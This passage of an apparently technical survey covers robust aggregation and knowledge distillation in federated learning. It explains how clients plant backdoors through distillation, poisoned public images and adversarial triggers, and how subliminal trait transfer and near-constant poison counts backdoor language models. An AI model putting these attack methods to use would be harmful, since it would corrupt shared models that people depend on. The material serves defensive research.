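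The fingerprints would allow a server to compare clients with different architectures, although it could not average their parameters. However, each client computes its own fingerprint and could send a forged one along with poisoned parameters, a weakness that Tijani and colleagues leave to future work. A server that receives complete edge models could prevent such forgery by computing the fingerprints itself, but it would have to run one optimisation per client in every round.

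## When honest devices disagree

Suppose ten clients label the same public photograph. Eight answer "cat" and two answer "lynx", all with full confidence. The photograph may show a cat, and the two clients that answered "lynx" are corrupted. Or it may show a lynx, and all ten clients are honest, but only those two had lynxes in their training data. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so any rule that uses only those messages must give the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

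The median, Krum and Cronus favor contributions that are close to the others, so their results follow the eight devices. FedOL weights contributions by confidence, so it can favor the two instead. If the eight were less certain, with an entropy of 1.5, and the two still had an entropy of 0, the two would get 53 percent of the weight (own arithmetic). The resulting label would be right if the two are honest and false if they are not.

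The safety margin for averaged probabilities doesn't help here either. It guarantees only that a top class leading by more than the corrupted fraction is also the honest clients' top class. "Cat" leads by 0.6 and at most 0.2 of the clients are corrupted, so the honest clients must favour "cat" on average. In the second case they are mistaken, and robust aggregation doesn't correct the mistake because it tries to recover their average.

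### The unavoidable error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem about gradients. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients, $g_i$ the gradient that client $i$ computes on its own data, and $\bar g_H$ the average of the honest gradients. The spread between honest clients is at most ζ² if, for every setting of the model's parameters,

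$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i-\bar g_H\rVert^2\;\le\;\zeta^2$$

Ideally, training ends where $\bar g_H$ is zero. The theorem states that when a fraction α of the clients may be corrupted, every training method has some case in which it ends with

$$\lVert \bar g_H\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

The proof is the lynx argument with numbers. Suppose the model has a single parameter $x$, and each client's loss is $(x-c)^2/2$, where $c$ is the value that best fits its data. Eight clients have $c=0$ and two have $c=5$. If all ten are honest, the best value for the group is 1. If the two are corrupted and only pretend to have such data, the best value is 0. The server cannot tell these cases apart, so it chooses the same $x$ in both. Even the best compromise, 0.5, is off by 0.5 in each case.

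In general, if the loss is lowest at $D$ for a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients and at 0 for the rest, the best values in the two cases are $\alpha D$ apart, so the error is at least $\alpha D/2$ in one of them. The spread when everyone is honest is $\alpha(1-\alpha)D^2$. Writing the squared error in terms of that spread gives the bound above. Longer training does not help, because the argument holds even if the server has every client's exact loss function.

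*Fixing by Mixing* uses the same bound, with $f/n$ for α and $G$ for ζ, and adds a limit for a single aggregation step. If a rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest clients' average squared distance from their mean, κ cannot be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$. With two corrupted clients out of ten, κ is at least one third.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the theorem no longer applies if the spread shrinks along with the honest gradient, so that it is at most $B^2\lVert\bar g_H\rVert^2$. One set of parameters then suits every honest client. A large network might come close to this, since it can learn cats from eight clients and lynxes from two without contradiction. However, their proof requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\alpha)$, where $c$ describes the quality of the aggregation rule and is at least 16 for the geometric median with their proposed repair. With 10 percent of clients corrupted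 ($\alpha = 0.1$), honest gradients would typically have to differ from their average by less than about a tenth of its length (own arithmetic). Clients with different data are unlikely to agree so closely, although the constants in the proof are probably much stricter than necessary.

### Losing rare classes without an attacker

Disagreement among honest devices can do harm even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of clients, about half with the value 1 and the rest with −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return whichever value is slightly more common.

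They then trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. Clients held different digits, and each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before. In a second experiment, every digit was equally common and five of 25 clients were corrupted. The corrupted clients all copied the message of one honest client, which the paper calls a mimic attack. None of the messages is false, but that client's data count too much. The table shows accuracy in percent. Bucketing is the repair explained in the next part, and centred clipping limits how far each client can pull the result from a starting guess.

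| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Every rule scored at least 97.7 percent when the clients' data were similar and nobody attacked, so the losses in the first column come from the uneven data. According to the paper, the networks that scored below 90 percent had learned only the two or three most common digits. A network that ignores seven of the ten digits can still reach a tolerable-sounding 80 percent, presumably because most of the test images showed the common ones.

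The plain mean and centred clipping, which both keep every client, do best in every column. Averaging probabilities is similar, since every client counts but none can move the result by more than its share. These experiments used ordinary federated learning, so they did not directly test small models that teach a larger one.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Both repairs average some of the clients' messages before the server applies the robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly sorts the clients into buckets of $s$, averages the messages in each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest messages by $s$. In the example with 1 and −1, about half of all pairs average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is 0, the correct value.

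However, one corrupted client can spoil its whole bucket. With ten clients in buckets of two, two corrupted clients can spoil two of the five buckets, which raises the corrupted fraction from 20 to 40 percent. The median can still tolerate that, but the paper's guarantee for Krum extends only to 25 percent. With three corrupted clients, most of the buckets could be corrupted.

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random buckets with nearest-neighbour mixing:

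1. For each client, the server finds the $n-f$ messages closest to that client's message, including the message itself.
2. It replaces the client's message with their average.
3. It applies a robust rule to the $n$ new messages.

Suppose six hospitals are certain that an X-ray shows pneumonia and five are certain that it shows heart failure. The average gives heart failure 45 percent, but the coordinate-wise median gives it 0 percent. If the server allows for two corrupted hospitals, it first replaces each hospital's message with the average of the nine messages closest to it, including itself. Heart failure then gets 33 percent in the averages for the first six hospitals and 56 percent in those for the other five, so the median becomes 33 percent (own arithmetic).

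Mixing also involves no randomness, whereas the outcome of bucketing depends on a random shuffle. *Fixing by Mixing* compared the two on handwritten digits with very uneven data and 4 of 17 clients corrupted. The table gives accuracy in percent under the worst of five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0 percent.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
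| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Each figure is the highest accuracy the network reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing helps every rule, but still leaves the network about 20 points or more below its accuracy without an attack. Bucketing makes the geometric median worse, perhaps because it raises the possible share of bad messages from 4 in 17 to 4 in 9. Mixing does not help against every attack, since under "little is enough" the geometric median reached 92.0 percent alone and 81.3 percent with mixing.

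The theory explains less of this improvement than it seems to. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing changes a rule's coefficient κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

The next table shows the guaranteed values of κ, where lower is better (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas).

| Corrupted clients | Lowest possible | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Geometric median, mixed | Krum | Krum, mixed |
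|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 16 | 8.0 | 18 |

Without mixing, Krum and the geometric median have almost the same guarantee with one corrupted client in 100 as with one in 20, because both can ignore an honest minority even when very few clients are corrupted. Mixing fixes this when corrupted clients are rare, but above roughly 10 percent, the proven guarantee is worse with mixing than without. In the experiment, 24 percent of clients were corrupted, so its good results were better than the theorem guarantees.

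Neither repair preserves the "lynx" label. With random pairs, at least three of the five buckets are "cat", so their median is too. With mixing and $f=2$, the eight "cat" clients average only one another and stay at "cat", while the averages of the two "lynx" clients drop to 25 percent "lynx". If the server sets $f=1$ instead, every client averages nine messages, and the median is 11 percent "lynx" (own arithmetic). Lowering $f$ to 1 therefore preserves more of the minority's information, but the guarantee then covers only one corrupted client.

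### What carries over to predictions

The definition of κ applies to any list of numbers, including a soft prediction. Bucketing and mixing also work on soft predictions, because they only take averages and an average of probability lists is a valid probability list. Roux and colleagues note that such steps could be combined with their defences for predictions. The mathematics makes this a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a central model would gain.

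The lower bound also applies here. The honest average is 100 percent "cat" in the first lynx case, and 80 percent "cat" and 20 percent "lynx" in the second. These averages are 0.28 apart, so every rule misses the honest average by at least 0.14 in at least one of the cases. For a corrupted fraction α, the unavoidable error is $\alpha/\sqrt2$, and the error of the plain mean of probabilities is at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ (own derivation).

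When clients send predictions and the honest ones may disagree completely, no rule can have a worst-case error less than half that of the plain mean. Robust rules can do much better than the mean only on inputs where the honest clients mostly agree. When clients send parameters instead, the plain mean's error has no limit, so a robust rule can improve on it far more.

A small error in the target causes only a small error in the central model's gradient, by the same argument that Roux and colleagues use for the plain mean. But this only keeps the central model close to the honest clients' average prediction. If most honest clients have no lynxes in their training data and misclassify them, the central model will learn the same mistake.

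### Different data

Uneven data are the most serious source of disagreement, because the differences between clients contain knowledge that the central model needs. In Ye and colleagues' harder test of FedOL, ten clients each held 20 of 100 classes, so on average only two clients had data for any given class (own arithmetic). The second lynx case was therefore the normal situation in that test. The other eight clients would not all choose the same wrong class, but a rule that trusts the majority would have few reliable answers to use. Two corrupted clients would also equal the average number of clients trained on the correct class.

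Collecting more data of the same kind does not resolve this disagreement. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that averaging over more examples per step can reduce disagreement between clients with similar data, but not between clients that hold different classes.

The evidence on how defences for predictions treat an honest specialist is weak. Roux and colleagues gave every client data from the same distribution, and drew the public set from it too, because uneven data cause serious problems even without attackers. Their figures for ExpGuard, Cronus and the geometric median therefore come from tests with no honest specialists.

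ExpGuard could reduce specialists' influence more than a rule that handles each image separately. Because it gives each client one weight for all images, a client that differs from the others only on lynxes would lose influence on dogs and horses too. Roux and colleagues also describe an earlier method for uneven data, Federated Robust Adaptive Distillation, in which clients send both parameters and predictions. The server weights each client's parameters by how well its predictions match those of the majority, so the two clients that classify lynxes correctly would again lose influence.

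For gradients, Ergisi and colleagues try to separate unusual clients from colluding ones. Their method, PRODIGY, scores a client higher if it is fairly close to the others, but lower if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar to it. They report that it works on strongly uneven data where other rules fail. The idea does not transfer directly to confident predictions, because honest clients often send identical lists. If eight clients all answer "cat" with probability 1, their dissimilarity and the distances in the other score are all zero, so the formula is undefined (own derivation). A server could compare whole sets of predictions instead, but two corrupted clients could also add small differences to their messages to avoid looking alike.

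### Different architectures

Two edge models with different architectures can learn different things from the same data, and their parameters cannot be compared directly. The difference may matter very little for predictions, since Chang and colleagues found that mixing four architectures in Cronus did not noticeably reduce accuracy on shopping records when there was no attack.

However, the four networks were similar, and each had one to three hidden layers. An image network built for phones and a large vision model differ far more from each other.

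It is also unclear whether Cronus can still detect false predictions when clients use different architectures. Tang and colleagues tested mixed client architectures under attack, but their setup used unbounded logits and had no central model.

### Weak models

Some edge models disagree with the others simply because they are bad. Chang and colleagues tested this by adding a network with no hidden layers, which can learn only simple relationships. Four clients with this network reached 70.1 percent working only with each other. The four clients then joined twelve others that used three of the better networks.

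| Clients' network | Four such clients alone | Twelve better clients | Twelve better and four weak clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer (weak) | 70.1 | – | 78.1 |
| One hidden layer | 85.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Two hidden layers, smaller | 85.9 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Two hidden layers, larger | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.1 |

The weak clients gained eight points, and the better ones changed by no more than 0.6. Chang and colleagues conclude that mixed groups always benefit everyone, but they base this on comparing groups of four with a group of 16 that also had more data. In the last two columns, which give a fairer comparison, two of the three better networks did slightly worse.

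The result also does not show that Cronus used the weak clients' predictions. All clients learn from the combined predictions whether or not the filter kept their own, so the weak clients would have improved even if the server had discarded everything they sent. Chang and colleagues do not report whose predictions the filter removed.

Averaging over enough clients largely cancels the random errors of weak models, and bucketing and mixing should help with these, but errors that small networks share remain. If every phone-sized model mistakes lynxes for large cats, adding more phones only makes the majority look more certain.

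Weak honest models can also help an attacker even when they are not filtered out and do not look suspicious. Suppose nine honest hospitals assign an average probability of 90 percent to the correct one of two diagnoses. An attacker would need to control more than 44 percent of all hospitals to flip the label. If weaker models assign the correct diagnosis only 55 percent, its lead among the honest hospitals falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and one corrupted hospital in ten is enough (own arithmetic). Better edge models may therefore protect the central model as much as a better aggregation rule does.

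### Who pays for filtering

When a server filters out an honest minority, overall accuracy barely drops. If one test photograph in a hundred shows a lynx, a central model that never learned to recognize lynxes loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, but it gets every lynx wrong. In the hospital example, the harm would fall entirely on the patients with the rare lung disease, and the hospital that treats them would get back a model trained without its contribution.

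Even with the minority's predictions kept, the central model may still label lynxes as cats, because the plain mean gives "cat" 80 percent and "lynx" 20 percent. But the 20 percent appears only on the lynx photographs, so the central model can learn that they differ from ordinary cats. An operator could then have an expert check images with an unusually high second probability. A strict filter removes the minority's predictions, so the operator would no longer have this signal to find those images.

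If the two clients are corrupted, keeping their predictions also has a cost, because they can flip the label wherever the honest clients are unsure. The choice depends on how likely it is that a client that stands out is corrupted. Call this probability $p$, the harm from admitting a false contribution $L_{\text{false}}$, and the harm from losing an honest one $L_{\text{lost}}$. Filtering is worthwhile if

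$$p > \frac{L_{\text{lost}}}{L_{\text{lost}}+L_{\text{false}}}$$

If missing the rare disease is four times as harmful as letting in a false prediction, the hospitals should filter only when they are more than 80 percent sure the client is corrupted. A client's distance from the others cannot justify that much certainty when specialists are common.

When one or two clients in ten are suspect and the server averages probabilities, the case for strict filtering is weak, because the bound already limits the harm from attacks, while the loss to specialists from filtering has no such limit. If nearly half the clients may be corrupted, well-designed attacks do serious damage to the plain mean, and an operator might accept losing some rare classes to save the common ones. To avoid that trade, the server needs evidence besides the messages, such as a few labelled lynx examples of its own. But *FedGuard*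 notes that defences based on trusted data also weaken when clients' data are very uneven, and a trusted sample without lynxes would count against the same two clients.

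## Backdoors that pass from small models to the central model

Misclassifying a rare class barely lowers the central model's accuracy, and a backdoor may not lower it at all. Suppose an intruder at one of the ten hospitals wants the university's model to label any X-ray with a small white square in one corner as healthy. The model's accuracy on ordinary X-rays would not reveal the backdoor, because they don't have the square.

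Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that it assigns to the attacker's class. One backdoored model in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and Wu, 2025) reached 81 percent clean accuracy and a 99 percent attack success rate. The same model trained without an attack reached 77 percent clean accuracy, so an operator who chose between them by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored one.

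The attack success rate also needs a baseline. In another test, a model trained without the trigger still classified 39 percent of chihuahua images containing the trigger as Egyptian cats, the attacker's chosen class.

### What has to reach the server

To plant a backdoor, a corrupted client trains its edge model $T$ on two tasks at once:

$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(T(x),y) + L(T(x+p),t)\,\big]$$

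Here $x$ is an ordinary input with the correct label $y$, $p$ is the trigger, $t$ is the attacker's target class and $L$ is the loss. The first term keeps the edge model accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second trains it to output $t$ whenever the input contains the trigger.

Once the backdoor is in the edge model's weights, a server that averages weights copies part of it directly. If the client sends predictions instead, the server receives only the edge model's predictions on the public set. On X-rays without a white square, these are much like a clean model's, so they teach the central model little about the square. The backdoor can reach the central model only if the public set contains the trigger or something that affects the edge model similarly, or if the predictions on ordinary inputs contain some hidden trace of the backdoor.

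### Clean photographs and artificial images

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared these possibilities. They trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10 photographs, putting a different trigger in 10 percent of each teacher's training images. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student, using either 10,000 clean photographs of the same kind or artificial images.

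Data-free distillation trains the student without real data like the data used to train the teacher. In one such method, ZSKT, a generator produces images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. The table shows attack success in percent for five of the ten triggers. The last column shows the results with a defence called ABD added.

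| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean photographs | Student, generated images | Generated images with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid in the corner | 99.9 | 4.3 | 96.9 | 0.7 |
| Watermark | 100 | 11.1 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
| Small square (Trojan 3×3) | 98.7 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 33.3 |
| Larger square (Trojan 8×8) | 99.6 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 9.3 |
| Nearly invisible pattern (l2_inv) | 100 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

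Teaching the students on clean photographs blocked most of the transfer. With the grid trigger, the student taught this way was also more accurate than the other, at 74.6 percent against 71.9, so the reduced transfer wasn't due to the students learning less overall.

Several backdoors pass from teacher to student through generated images because the generator searches for images on which the two models' outputs differ. A new student has not learned the trigger, so its outputs differ strongly from the teacher's on any image that contains it. The generator can therefore produce something close to the trigger without having been given an example.

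A backdoor can also pass to the student without a generator. In a third type of test, Hong and colleagues cut training images out of a single large photograph, with no trigger in it and no help from the teacher. The watermark still reached 100 percent attack success and the grid 99.6 percent. The student evidently learned the backdoor from the teacher's answers to these unfamiliar images. Hong and colleagues suggest that random patterns in the image patches can resemble the watermark.

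An operator who has no suitable public images and uses whatever photographs are available may therefore face a greater risk than one whose images resemble the clients' own. The university has no scans, so it may be in this position. FedEEC needs no public set, but a corrupted device could upload embeddings of images that contain the trigger, along with the attacker's label, although the compression might remove the trigger.

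The students in all these tests were smaller than their teachers, whereas in edge-to-cloud training the student is usually larger. In one comparison, the grid trigger's success on generated images fell from 96.9 to 4.6 percent with a teacher about three times as large. This is weak evidence about a small teacher and a large student, but it is a reason not to assume that results for one pair of models hold for another.

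ABD has two parts. The first needs access to the teacher's internal layers, because the server shuffles the channels in the last ones. This usually ruins the prediction for an ordinary image, which depends on many channels, but a triggered image often keeps its label because a backdoor relies on only a few. The server then avoids images that keep their label or gives them less weight. The second part needs access to the student. The server searches for a single small pattern that changes the student's answers on most images, then trains the student to ignore it.

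A server that receives only predictions has no teacher to shuffle, so it can use only the second part of the defence. When Hong and colleagues tested this part alone, attack success fell from 87.8 to 76.2 percent for the grid and from 93.9 to 44.1 percent for the watermark. Shuffling alone, which needs the whole edge model, reduced attack success to 0.3 percent for the grid and 57.0 percent for the watermark. The combined defence lowers accuracy by 3 to 9 points for the first three triggers in the table.

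### Triggers that a clean public set already contains

A clean public set offers less protection if the attacker chooses a trigger that already appears in it. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, distinguish artificial triggers, such as a white square, from semantic ones, which are natural features such as the green colour of a car. If some of the public X-rays show a pacemaker, a corrupted hospital can answer "healthy" on those and honestly on the rest, even without a backdoored edge model. But if the server averages probabilities, one corrupted hospital in ten can flip the label only on pacemaker X-rays where the honest hospitals are unsure.

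This attack also makes it harder to identify the client responsible. ExpGuard adds up each client's deviations over the whole public set, and false answers on the one X-ray in a hundred that shows a pacemaker may add little to the total. A median doesn't have this weakness if it is computed separately for each X-ray.

An attacker can also design an artificial trigger to survive distillation. The anti-distillation backdoor attack, published in 2021, adjusts the trigger while the teacher trains and uses a stand-in student to check that the backdoor passes to the student. Hong and colleagues got their low figures for clean photographs with triggers that were not designed this way.

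### A contaminated public set

Public images often come from the web or from several contributors, so an attacker may be able to add some. Simply adding photographs of deer with a white square and the label "frog" achieves little if the server takes its labels from the clients, because honest edge models have never learned the trigger and still classify the images as "deer".

Ma and colleagues measured this effect with one clean teacher. Their student learned partly from the labels supplied with the images and partly from the teacher's answers:

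$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

When the student learned only from the labels ($\lambda=0$), ordinary poisoned images gave an attack success rate close to 100 percent on CIFAR-10. Attack success fell almost to zero as the teacher's share of the training signal rose to 100 percent ($\lambda=1$). Distillation defends against the attack here because a clean teacher's predictions conflict with the false labels.

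Their own attack avoids this problem by making the clean teacher produce the false label. The attacker alters a deer photograph very slightly, so that a person still sees a deer but the teacher classifies it as a frog, and then adds the white square. Because the square repeatedly appears with the label "frog" during training, the student learns to connect the two. At test time, adding the square to an otherwise unaltered deer photograph is enough to make the student classify it as a frog.

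The teacher was a ResNet-18, and the student was a similar network with about half the parameters. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success, in percent, for three ways of altering the photographs.

| Alteration | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.5$ | Attack success, $\lambda=0.5$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=1$ | Attack success, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 74 | 4 | 77 | 3 |
| Many small steps (PGD) | 79 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
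| One larger step (FGSM) | 70 | 68 | 82 | 24 |
| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | 78 | 13 | 82 | 6 |

The columns for $\lambda=1$ most closely match designs such as FedOL, where the central model learns only from the edge models' answers. PGD succeeded almost completely even there. The CW alteration failed, probably because the student learned to recognise the alteration itself, which is missing at test time, or because the teacher's false answers were too unstable once the square was added.

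In these tests the attacker altered copies of every deer photograph in the training set. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing only 10 percent of the deer photographs, which is 500 of the 50,000 images in the distillation set, or 1 percent (own arithmetic). The attack still succeeded about 75 percent of the time, and accuracy hardly changed.

They also tested ten ImageNet classes, using an image generator to turn chihuahuas gradually into Egyptian cats. For $\lambda=0.5$ they report attack success between 94 and 98 percent for three combinations of teacher and student, including two with different architectures or a transformer as teacher. These figures are less reliable. In a separate analysis, adding the square to ordinary chihuahua photographs produced the answer "Egyptian cat" at most 19 percent of the time, which suggests that the student had mainly learned the manipulation. In the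 same analysis, they report that for $\lambda=0$, about 70 percent of the manipulated images received the answer "chihuahua" and over 90 percent "Egyptian cat", which cannot both be true.

If the CIFAR-10 attack worked against a group of edge models, the attacker would not need to corrupt any clients. The honest clients would themselves output "frog", so robust aggregation would not help.

The attack would, however, need images that mislead most of the honest edge models. Ma and colleagues' attacker could test every image on the single teacher and discard those that failed, but an outsider cannot query ten private edge models. A corrupted client could instead test images on its own edge model, or on the central model in designs that send it back each round. Mixed architectures might make the attack harder, since an image altered to mislead one network may not mislead another. Honest clients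 would then disagree about an image that looks ordinary, which would also warn the server.

Ma and colleagues propose that operators discard images whose predicted label changes after a small alteration, and that they look for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class. Neither measure has been tested in their work. None of their students was larger than its teacher, so it is still unknown how readily a larger central model would learn such a trigger.

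### Filtering whole models before distillation

A server that receives whole edge models can average their weights, run them on clean inputs and distil the answers, or do both. *Robust Knowledge Distillation*, or RKD, does both, after a filter. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, describe each round as follows:

1. The server measures the angle between each client's list of parameters and that of the current central model.
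2. It groups clients with similar angles and keeps the group that is on average closest to the central model.
3. It computes the coordinate-wise median of the models in that group and drops any model too far from it.
4. It averages the remaining models to get a new central model.
5. It averages their logits on unlabelled images, equal in number to 16 percent of the training data, and trains the new central model to match them.

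All clients use the same architecture, as step 1 requires, so the experiments don't test transfer from small models to a larger one.

The experiments had 30 clients, of which 20, 40 or 60 percent were corrupted. Each corrupted client put a trigger into half of its data. Alharbi and colleagues also varied how unevenly the classes were distributed between clients. In the most uneven setting, most clients had data from only a few classes. They report that RKD kept accuracy above 80 percent and attack success below 17 percent, and that it did better than seven other methods on uneven data. In the most uneven setting, some of the other methods had low attack success only because their models had collapsed and were learning very little.

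Tests with parts of RKD removed showed that the filter provides most of the protection against the backdoor, while distillation restores accuracy that would otherwise be lost to uneven data. Distillation alone worked reasonably well when 20 percent of clients were corrupted, but it was much weaker at 40 percent and failed at 60 percent. With the filter alone, attack success stayed low, but accuracy was about 20 points lower.

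This fits the other experiments, which suggest that distillation does not transfer a backdoor when the central model starts clean and gets answers unaffected by the backdoor on every input it learns from. In RKD, the central model starts as an average of client models, so if one backdoored model gets through the filter, the starting weights contain part of the backdoor. Training on clean images then does little to remove it, because the trigger never appears. FedDistill avoids this problem by starting each round from new random weights.

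RKD's filter can work even when most clients are corrupted because it scores client models by their similarity to the current central model, not by their agreement with the majority. But a corrupted client could exploit this by returning the central model almost unchanged, with only a small addition for the backdoor. It could then score better than an honest hospital whose model changed a lot after training on unusual patients. Alharbi and colleagues tested attacks that adapt to the central model, but none in which the attacker could see the honest clients' updates.

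The filter also depends on its minimum group size, though the effect is puzzling. Attack success was high when the size was fixed at 2. But the recommended formula starts at 6 for 30 clients and falls by one each round, so it also reaches 2 after four rounds (own arithmetic). Either those first rounds largely decide whether the backdoor gets into the central model, or the software uses a different formula.

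### Combining a filter with clean training

Fenaux and colleagues tested a more capable attacker, who knows the defence and sees all the honest updates before sending false ones. They let δ stand for the distance between the average honest update and the average corrupted one. A filter or robust rule stops a backdoor when δ is above some value $\delta_1$, since large deviations stand out or lose their influence. Further training on clean data removes a backdoor when δ is below some value $\delta_2$, since a small change is easy to undo. An attacker who faces both defences can succeed only when

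$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, no such value exists. If only one of the two defences is in place, the attacker can evade it by making the deviation smaller or larger.

The experiments used 20 clients with the same architecture. One corrupted client was enough to defeat either Krum or clean training alone. The server then combined each of three filters with further training on 2,000 clean images, about 4 percent of the training data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with eight corrupted clients, in percent. FLAME groups updates by direction, then limits their size and adds noise. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance.

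| Filter | Corrupted clients that defeated the filter alone | Attack success, combined | Accuracy, combined | Attack success, uneven data | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 70.1 |
| Krum | 1 | 26.9 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 73.3 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 35.5 | 79.6 | 37.9 | 74.3 |

Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, but their threshold for defeat is 50 percent attack success. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of marked images still received the attacker's label. Accuracy was also lower than the 83 to 85 percent they measured with no defence. Other combinations failed, including clean training with a median of group averages, which two corrupted clients were enough to defeat.

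The evidence that the defense works against a fully informed attacker is weaker than it looks, because the attacks target only the filter, not the filter combined with clean training. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack against the filter must also be the best against the combination, since it makes the change δ as large as the filter allows. They assume that only the size of δ matters, but an attacker might find a change of the same size that survives clean training better.

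The second half of the defence, clean training, should be easier to use in edge-to-cloud training than the first. It needs only the central model and some trusted labelled data, so the edge models' architectures don't matter. The university could perhaps afford 2,000 labelled X-rays, though they would be expensive. It is unknown whether 2,000 would still be enough for a much larger central model.

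### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Work on language models gives some reason to doubt that an edge model's answers to clean inputs are mostly harmless, as they have seemed so far. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studies further. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal.

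The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher whose output favored cats, a student named the cat 3 percent of the time when all its parameters could change, and 87 percent of the time when it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

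Nief, Fu and colleagues concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that medium-sized adapters transfer a preference best. Feng and colleagues attribute that result to learning rates that did not suit each adapter size. After correcting for this, they found that transfer declines steadily as the adapter grows. They also transferred a preference through full training by using far more data, so the effect does not depend on adapters.

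Another of Nief and colleagues' results is closer to a backdoor. They trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9 percent of the time when the same instruction was present at test time and 13.0 percent of the time without any opening instruction, compared with 8.9 percent before training. The instruction worked much like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one.

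Sending less information may not stop a backdoor from passing to the central model. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student model matched only a random selection of the numbers in a teacher's internal features. The student still picked up almost all of the teacher's preference when it matched 500 numbers, and the preference largely disappeared only when it matched one.

When edge and central models share a base model, a few corrupted clients may be able to pass on a backdoor even if their inputs and outputs look clean. The risk is probably greater in adapter designs, where the models always share a base and are trained in a way that favours transfer. It should be smaller when a phone-sized image network teaches a large vision model with a different architecture.

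These experiments do not closely resemble a federation. A single teacher supplied all the student's training data, whereas a corrupted client would be one of ten or a hundred, and the server would mix its answers with honest ones. The traits were also simple. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), an instruction to the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and it failed to transfer a more complex statement, that AI is superior to humans. None of these studies tested whether a hidden preference survives averaging with honest teachers, which an operator would need to know.

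### When a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough

An operator might hope that a larger central model, trained on more honest data, would dilute a few clients' contributions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

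With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

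This is most relevant to designs such as FedEEC, where each client supplies its own labelled training examples. If 500 devices each contributed 100 images, three devices could supply 250 poisoned ones (our calculation), and adding more honest devices would not remove any of them. The number needed for images could be very different from 250.

When clients' predictions are averaged, every client labels the same public inputs, so a corrupted client cannot determine any example's label alone. Adding honest clients therefore dilutes the attack, unless the attacker has contaminated the public set so that honest clients give the false label too.

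Souly and colleagues trained their models directly on documents, with no clients, teachers or aggregation in between, so the threshold of 250 documents does not directly apply to distillation. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at rates that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. If a client attacks once and leaves, its backdoor may therefore weaken over later rounds.

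## Language models trained from adapters and uploaded small models

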